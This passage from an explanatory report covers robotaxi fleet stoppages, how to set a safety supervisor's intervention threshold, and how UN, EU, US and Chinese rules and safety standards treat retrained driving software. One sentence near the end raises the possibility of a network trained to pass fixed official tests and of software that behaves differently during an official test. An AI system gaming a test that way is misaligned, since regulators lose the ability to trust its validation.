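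City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark junctions the fleet crossed, although some cars had probably stopped behind other cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

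Waymo told the state utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even three such instances can matter, because a 40-minute delay to an ambulance can be as serious as a crash. Such a delay does not appear in crash statistics.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had also adjusted the driving system, increased training for hotline staff and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. But SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge the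 company could now handle.

Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car to cross while the car in front of it is still waiting. Ranking requests by urgency may help with this problem. Smith suspects that poor queue management can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

### Where to set the threshold

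Waymo's change reduces the number of cars that wait in traffic, but staff no longer check some of the crossings they would have checked before. A supervisor involves the same trade-off. It intervenes when its estimate of danger passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer hazards but brakes more often for no reason, which leads to rear-end collisions and blocked roads.

Let $H$ be the number of crashes the component would cause in a million miles without a supervisor, and $c$ the supervisor's coverage. Let $F$ be the number of needless brakings over the same distance, and $r$ the chance that one of them causes a crash. Then

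$$\text{crashes per million miles} = H(1-c) + rF$$

In this illustration, with invented rates, $H$ is 10 and $r$ is 1 in 1,000:

| Threshold | Hazards caught | Needless brakings | Crashes from missed hazards | Crashes from needless braking | Total crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80% | 50 | 2 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Medium | 95% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Low | 99% | 20,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 |

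The medium threshold gives the fewest crashes. But a missed hazard may kill a pedestrian, while a rear-end collision caused by needless braking often only dents a bumper. If designers consider a crash from a missed hazard at least 48 times as bad as one from needless braking, the low threshold is best. They have to choose how much weight to give each kind of crash, as they do when they set the penalty for a crash in reinforcement learning.

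Even the medium threshold requires a very accurate monitor. At an average of 25 mph and ten checks a second, the monitor makes 1.44 billion checks in a million miles, so 1,000 needless brakings amount to one false alarm per 1.44 million checks.

Retraining the component can change which threshold is best. Suppose an update reduces $H$ from 10 to 1 and the supervisor still catches the same share of hazards. At the medium threshold, the total is 1.05 crashes, slightly more than the one that would happen without a supervisor. At the high threshold, it is 0.25. As the component improves, the supervisor's own errors matter more, so engineers need to review the threshold after each update.

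Public figures for needless braking in robotaxis are scarce. The closest is in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closes an investigation into Cruise. The regulator analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes involving hard braking, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and resulted in injury. The count includes all hard braking, justified or not, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but it does suggest that the invented figure of one crash per 1,000 needless brakings is not absurd.

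In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software because it could make cars brake unexpectedly, for instance when it mispredicted the path of a vehicle close behind. NHTSA closed its investigation after the company presented data showing fewer hard-braking incidents with its updates. The investigation also covered cars that had become immobilised. None of the cases NHTSA reviewed had led to a crash or injury, but it concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights come on.

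### When a whole fleet stops

A single stopped car is usually a nuisance that other drivers can avoid and an operator can clear. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in a given hour. If the stops are independent, the operator should expect one an hour, and a small recovery crew would probably be enough, because the chance of ten or more stops in the same hour is only about one in ten million.

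The calculation fails when the stops have a common cause. All the cars may run the same software, depend on the same remote service and be caught in the same blackout or storm. An update that makes a monitor too sensitive could send every car that receives it into fail-safe mode within hours. A staged rollout limits this risk, but it does not help when a citywide event exposes a weakness present in every version.

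Robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stall in Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Police suspected that a system failure had triggered safety stops (Caixin Global, 2026). This preliminary explanation leaves open whether an update played any part.

Stopping the cars did not make everyone safe. AP reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. One saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

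A stopped car may also become harder to move over time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge during gridlock around the Fourth of July holiday in 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. In November, Waymo cars blocked junctions during heavy rain, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo cars had driven into water earlier that year. Stopping before the water is safer for the passengers, but if many cars stop at once, they can obstruct a city that is already dealing with an emergency.

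Operators therefore have to plan for the fleet as a whole. During the December power cut, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park where appropriate, and brought them back to depots in waves. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that also cover lost communications and emergencies that overwhelm remote staff and recovery crews. If the wireless network fails, a car that depends on remote confirmation may be unable to get it.

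### Returning to normal driving

Who decides when a car may resume normal driving depends on why it stopped. After a brief intervention, the supervisor can return control automatically once its conditions are met. A car that is unsure about a junction may wait for remote staff to confirm its plan. After a fault, the people who repair the car decide. Under Cruise's rules, a car in states 2 to 5 received no new trips, and field staff had to collect a car in states 3 to 5.

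The operator usually decides when a whole fleet returns to service. When Waymo suspended service during the November floods, it told customers in its app that rides would resume when road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear. After the crash in October 2023, Cruise first installed its corrected software in test cars with human supervisors, and promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to the road.

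A regulator can suspend or restrict driverless cars without leaving the decision to the operator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, two days before the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. When the department banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it said the ban would stay until the company had demonstrated effective corrective action. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department will then review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume.

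## What do standards and regulators require when a learned component changes?

California's November 2026 ban on Waymo driving on its freeways applied to software that had not needed federal approval. In the United States, manufacturers decide for themselves whether a vehicle is fit for sale, and regulators step in afterwards. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, an authority must first approve the type of vehicle, a system called type approval. The manufacturer may then sell any number of vehicles that match the approved type. Retraining complicates type approval because a car with a new network may no longer match the approved type.

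### UN Regulation 156 on software updates

Many type-approval rules come from United Nations regulations under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021, covers software updates. It applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, as the software company itemis explains in *UNECE R156*.

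The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and record updates. Before each release, it must identify the vehicles that will receive the update, confirm that the software is compatible with them, and determine which other systems depend on the part that changes. It must also assess whether the update affects any approved system, which in the 2021 text means checking whether entries in the approval documents will change, whether the old test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether changed functions affect the approval.

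If the answer to all of these is no, the manufacturer records its assessment and can release the update without a new approval. If the approval is affected, the authority must extend it, possibly after more tests. A change that turns the vehicle into a different type needs a new approval.

Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a system that keeps a car in its motorway lane at up to 60 km/h. An update that raises the limit to 130 km/h changes an entry in the documents, so the approval needs at least an extension. If the manufacturer only retrains the network that detects lane markings, the documents and functions stay the same, and the need for an extension depends on whether the old test results still apply to the car. Engineers have to repeat the tests to find out.

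In September 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles considered that any new version of AI software relevant to type approval must be approved under Regulation 156 before deployment, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The carmakers' association OICA agreed. In 2023, CLEPA and OICA told the working party that existing UN vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it.

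Regulation 156 also gives approved software an identification number, the RXSWIN. Under the 2021 text, the manufacturer has to change this number only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. A car could therefore receive a retrained network and keep its old number, and an inspector reading it would not know that the network had changed. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156*, 2026).

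This procedure is poorly suited to online learning. The regulation defines a software update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters. When a network adjusts itself during a drive, there is no such package to assess.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving systems, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of a UN regulation for countries with type approval and a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs.

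The UN regulation had been voted on but was not yet in force at the end of November 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the member countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted, and takes effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

The global technical regulation has no direct effect on carmakers. NHTSA explained in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), published in January before the vote, that each country is expected to start a process to bring some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot do so notifies the World Forum and explains why.

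According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both drafts rely more on duties placed on the manufacturer than on fixed tests with pass marks. The manufacturer must have a safety management system covering how it develops and operates the vehicles, a safety case for the driving system, and a process for monitoring the vehicles in service and reporting problems. This approach suits retraining better than a single track test because an auditor can examine how the company decides which evidence to repeat. But it depends heavily on the auditor's ability to find weaknesses in an argument that the company wrote about its own product.

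NHTSA's outline of the draft has no separate item on systems that learn in the vehicle. A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by the regulatory catalogue GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not train in the field. It adds that retraining creates a new version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment, and an update under Regulation 156. The statement about training in the field describes current practice and is not a ban. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, had wanted a ban and listed "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed" among its positions in a slide presentation (2021).

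More detail may follow. The UN's working group on AI plans to submit a reference document to the World Forum in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the next phase of the automated driving rules include an emergency recovery plan, held by manufacturers, for fleet-level failures. The plan would cover events like the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan.

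### What the safety standards ask for

Regulators can ask for a safety case without specifying how to build one, so engineers turn to industry standards for guidance. Four standards matter most here. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a regulator or customer requires them.

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. For every proposed change, engineers carry out an impact analysis, listing the affected documents and components, judging the effect on safety, and planning the work they have to repeat. In a careful analysis of a retrained network, they would have to list every test of its behaviour.

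A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has failed. For example, a camera network may miss a pedestrian in low sun because it never learned to handle such images. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Under the standard, engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then try to reduce the hazardous groups. They keep watching for new hazards after release. A regression makes this classification out of date because a scenario recorded as safe becomes hazardous, and nobody knows until a test or an incident reveals it.

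ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adds work specific to machine learning, such as setting requirements for training data, testing the trained model and assembling the argument that it is safe. It also covers measures during operation. If monitoring reveals a weakness and the developer retrains the model, the developer has to repeat the affected steps for the new version. AMLAS and transfer assurance, described earlier, give more detail on how to organise that work.

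UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for road tests. The developer also needs safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether claims in the safety case are still true. Suppose the case claims that the perception system loses track of a nearby pedestrian less than once in 10,000 encounters. If cars on the road lose track of pedestrians five times that often after an update, the claim is false and the developer has to fix the system or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

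Of the four, UL 4600 comes closest to covering online learning, because its safety case has to address changes in learned behaviour after deployment. But the developer still has to find a safety argument that holds for parameters nobody has seen. ISO/PAS 8800 is designed for versions that developers train, test and release, and the impact analysis in ISO 26262 depends on somebody proposing a change before it happens.

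### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the duties that the AI Act, adopted in 2024, places on providers of high-risk AI systems do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by older laws on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety from nearly all of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to consider the Act's technical requirements when writing future rules under those laws. The Commission's existing rules include *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers type approval for fully automated vehicles.

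The Act has two provisions on systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Article 15 requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A cruise control that learned from its own following distances would be a simple example. The Commission has to take this requirement, among others, into account for vehicles.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if the system learns in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and described at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Commission does not have to consider this provision for vehicles, so the EU has no general rule that lets a car learn within limits approved in advance.

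The idea could still be useful for vehicles. Hyundai's cruise control, for instance, adjusts only a few quantities, and engineers can test both ends of each range before the car goes on sale. But a perception network has millions of parameters, and engineers can infer little from limits on each one about which pedestrians the network will detect. The regions of parameters that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified are a technical counterpart to the legal idea, but they bound only an average error on one task.

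### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

Under American law, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicles comply with the federal motor vehicle safety standards. NHTSA writes the standards and can test vehicles later, but does not approve them before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of them specifies how well a robotaxi's driving software must perform, so a company can install a retrained version without asking the agency.

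The company's main federal duty begins when it decides that a safety defect exists. It then has five working days to notify NHTSA, and it must also tell the owners and provide a free remedy. These duties apply even if the company can fix the defect over the air. It can make the repair before the recall, as Waymo did with its school-bus fault. In such cases, the recall mainly creates a public record of the fault and its cause, which NHTSA can check the remedy against.

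If problems continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy works. It can ask the company for data and press for another recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order one, but only after a formal procedure.

NHTSA finds defects partly through crash reports, which companies must submit for automated and Level 2 systems. In 2026 it asked to renew this programme for three years with fewer requirements, to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. The reports are useful for comparing crashes before and after an update, but not for finding faults that have not yet caused a crash.

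States license drivers and control who may operate on their roads, and California also issues permits for driverless cars. Each permit covers a stated operational design domain, so a company needs the state's agreement to expand that domain but not to retrain its software within it. On 28 April 2026 the state adopted rules that allow the Department of Motor Vehicles to impose targeted operating restrictions. A regulator that can only suspend a permit has to choose between stopping a whole fleet and leaving a known fault on the road. The freeway ban on Waymo was narrower, so its cars could continue to carry passengers on city streets.

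### China's rules on over-the-air updates

China requires manufacturers to file updates with the government before sending them to cars. Under an April 2022 notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the procedure depends on what the update changes. An update that does not affect safety or other regulated performance can go ahead after filing. If it does affect them, the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle still meets the rules. The ministry must approve updates for automated driving at level 3 or above.

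In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of these updates and made clear that recall rules apply to any update that removes a safety defect. A national standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like UN Regulation 156, it requires manufacturers to manage updates through a documented system.

China published a separate standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Under its detailed fail-safe requirements, a level 3 car whose driver does not take over must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, changing lanes if necessary. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can switch the system on again only after restarting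 the car.

### Approval first or correction afterwards

The table shows what happens in each system when a company retrains a robotaxi's network without adding a function or extending its operational design domain.

| | Before release | If the new version proves unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN type approval | The manufacturer assesses the update; the authority acts if it affects an approval | The authority can require corrections or withdraw the approval |
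| United States, federal | No approval | Recall, and a recall query if the remedy seems inadequate |
| California | No new permit within the same domain | Restriction or suspension of the permit |
| China | Filing, and approval for changes to automated driving functions | Recall |

An authority that examines an update before release can find missing tests, a weak safety case or poor performance in staged situations. Staged tests can expose some faults far faster than ordinary driving. Suppose a new version wrongly passes one stopped school bus in ten. In 50 staged encounters, the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.9^{50}$, or more than 99%. On the road, the same fault might appear only once in a million miles, because a car rarely encounters a stopped school bus. But someone has to think of testing with a school bus, and Waymo's August 2025 release gave no obvious reason to, because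 it changed the prediction of other road users' intentions. Repeating a fixed set of tests on every version would help, although a developer could train its network specifically to do well on them. The FIA therefore wanted authorities to be able to detect software that behaves differently during an official test.

Correction after release can deal with faults that nobody anticipated, because it uses evidence from real traffic, but the public is exposed to those faults first. In the school-bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation.

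Approval has a safety cost too when the update is itself a repair. Suppose the old software causes $a$ dangerous events a week and the update would end them, but approval takes $D$ weeks. With probability $q$, the update also introduces a new fault that causes $b$ events a week and would last $T$ weeks before correction. If the authority would detect such a fault with probability $k$, approval prevents more events than it allows when

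$$q\,k\,b\,T > a\,D$$

If $a=b$, $T=8$ and $k=0.5$, a four-week approval can't be worthwhile, because $q$ would have to be greater than 1. A three-day approval is worthwhile if more than about 11% of repairs introduce such a fault. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a reliable value of $q$ for robotaxis. If an update adds a feature without repairing anything, $a$ is zero and waiting for approval doesn't reduce safety.

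An authority can take longer to examine a fix if the cars' operation is restricted in the meantime. For example, if the cars stay off freeways while the authority examines a freeway fix, the old fault causes almost no events. This favours using both systems together, by restricting operation immediately and then checking the remedy before lifting the restriction. California is doing this with Waymo's freeway driving.

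Manufacturers have reasons to accept advance approval if the rules are the same everywhere. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA welcomes the new UN rules as a clearer path to market and expects demand for what it calls "lifecycle safety evidence". American officials have been more hesitant. In 2022 the US representative on the UN working party questioned the need to regulate AI at all. By January 2026 the United States was praising the draft rules on automated driving, but NHTSA still asked the public whether they conflicted with American standards or would hold back innovation.

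In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, supports common requirements and tests because national differences had confused developers and regulators and because he expects common rules to improve safety. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA is more cautious in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, where he calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology. His caution seems right for software that changes every few weeks, because an approval can cover only the versions that somebody has examined.
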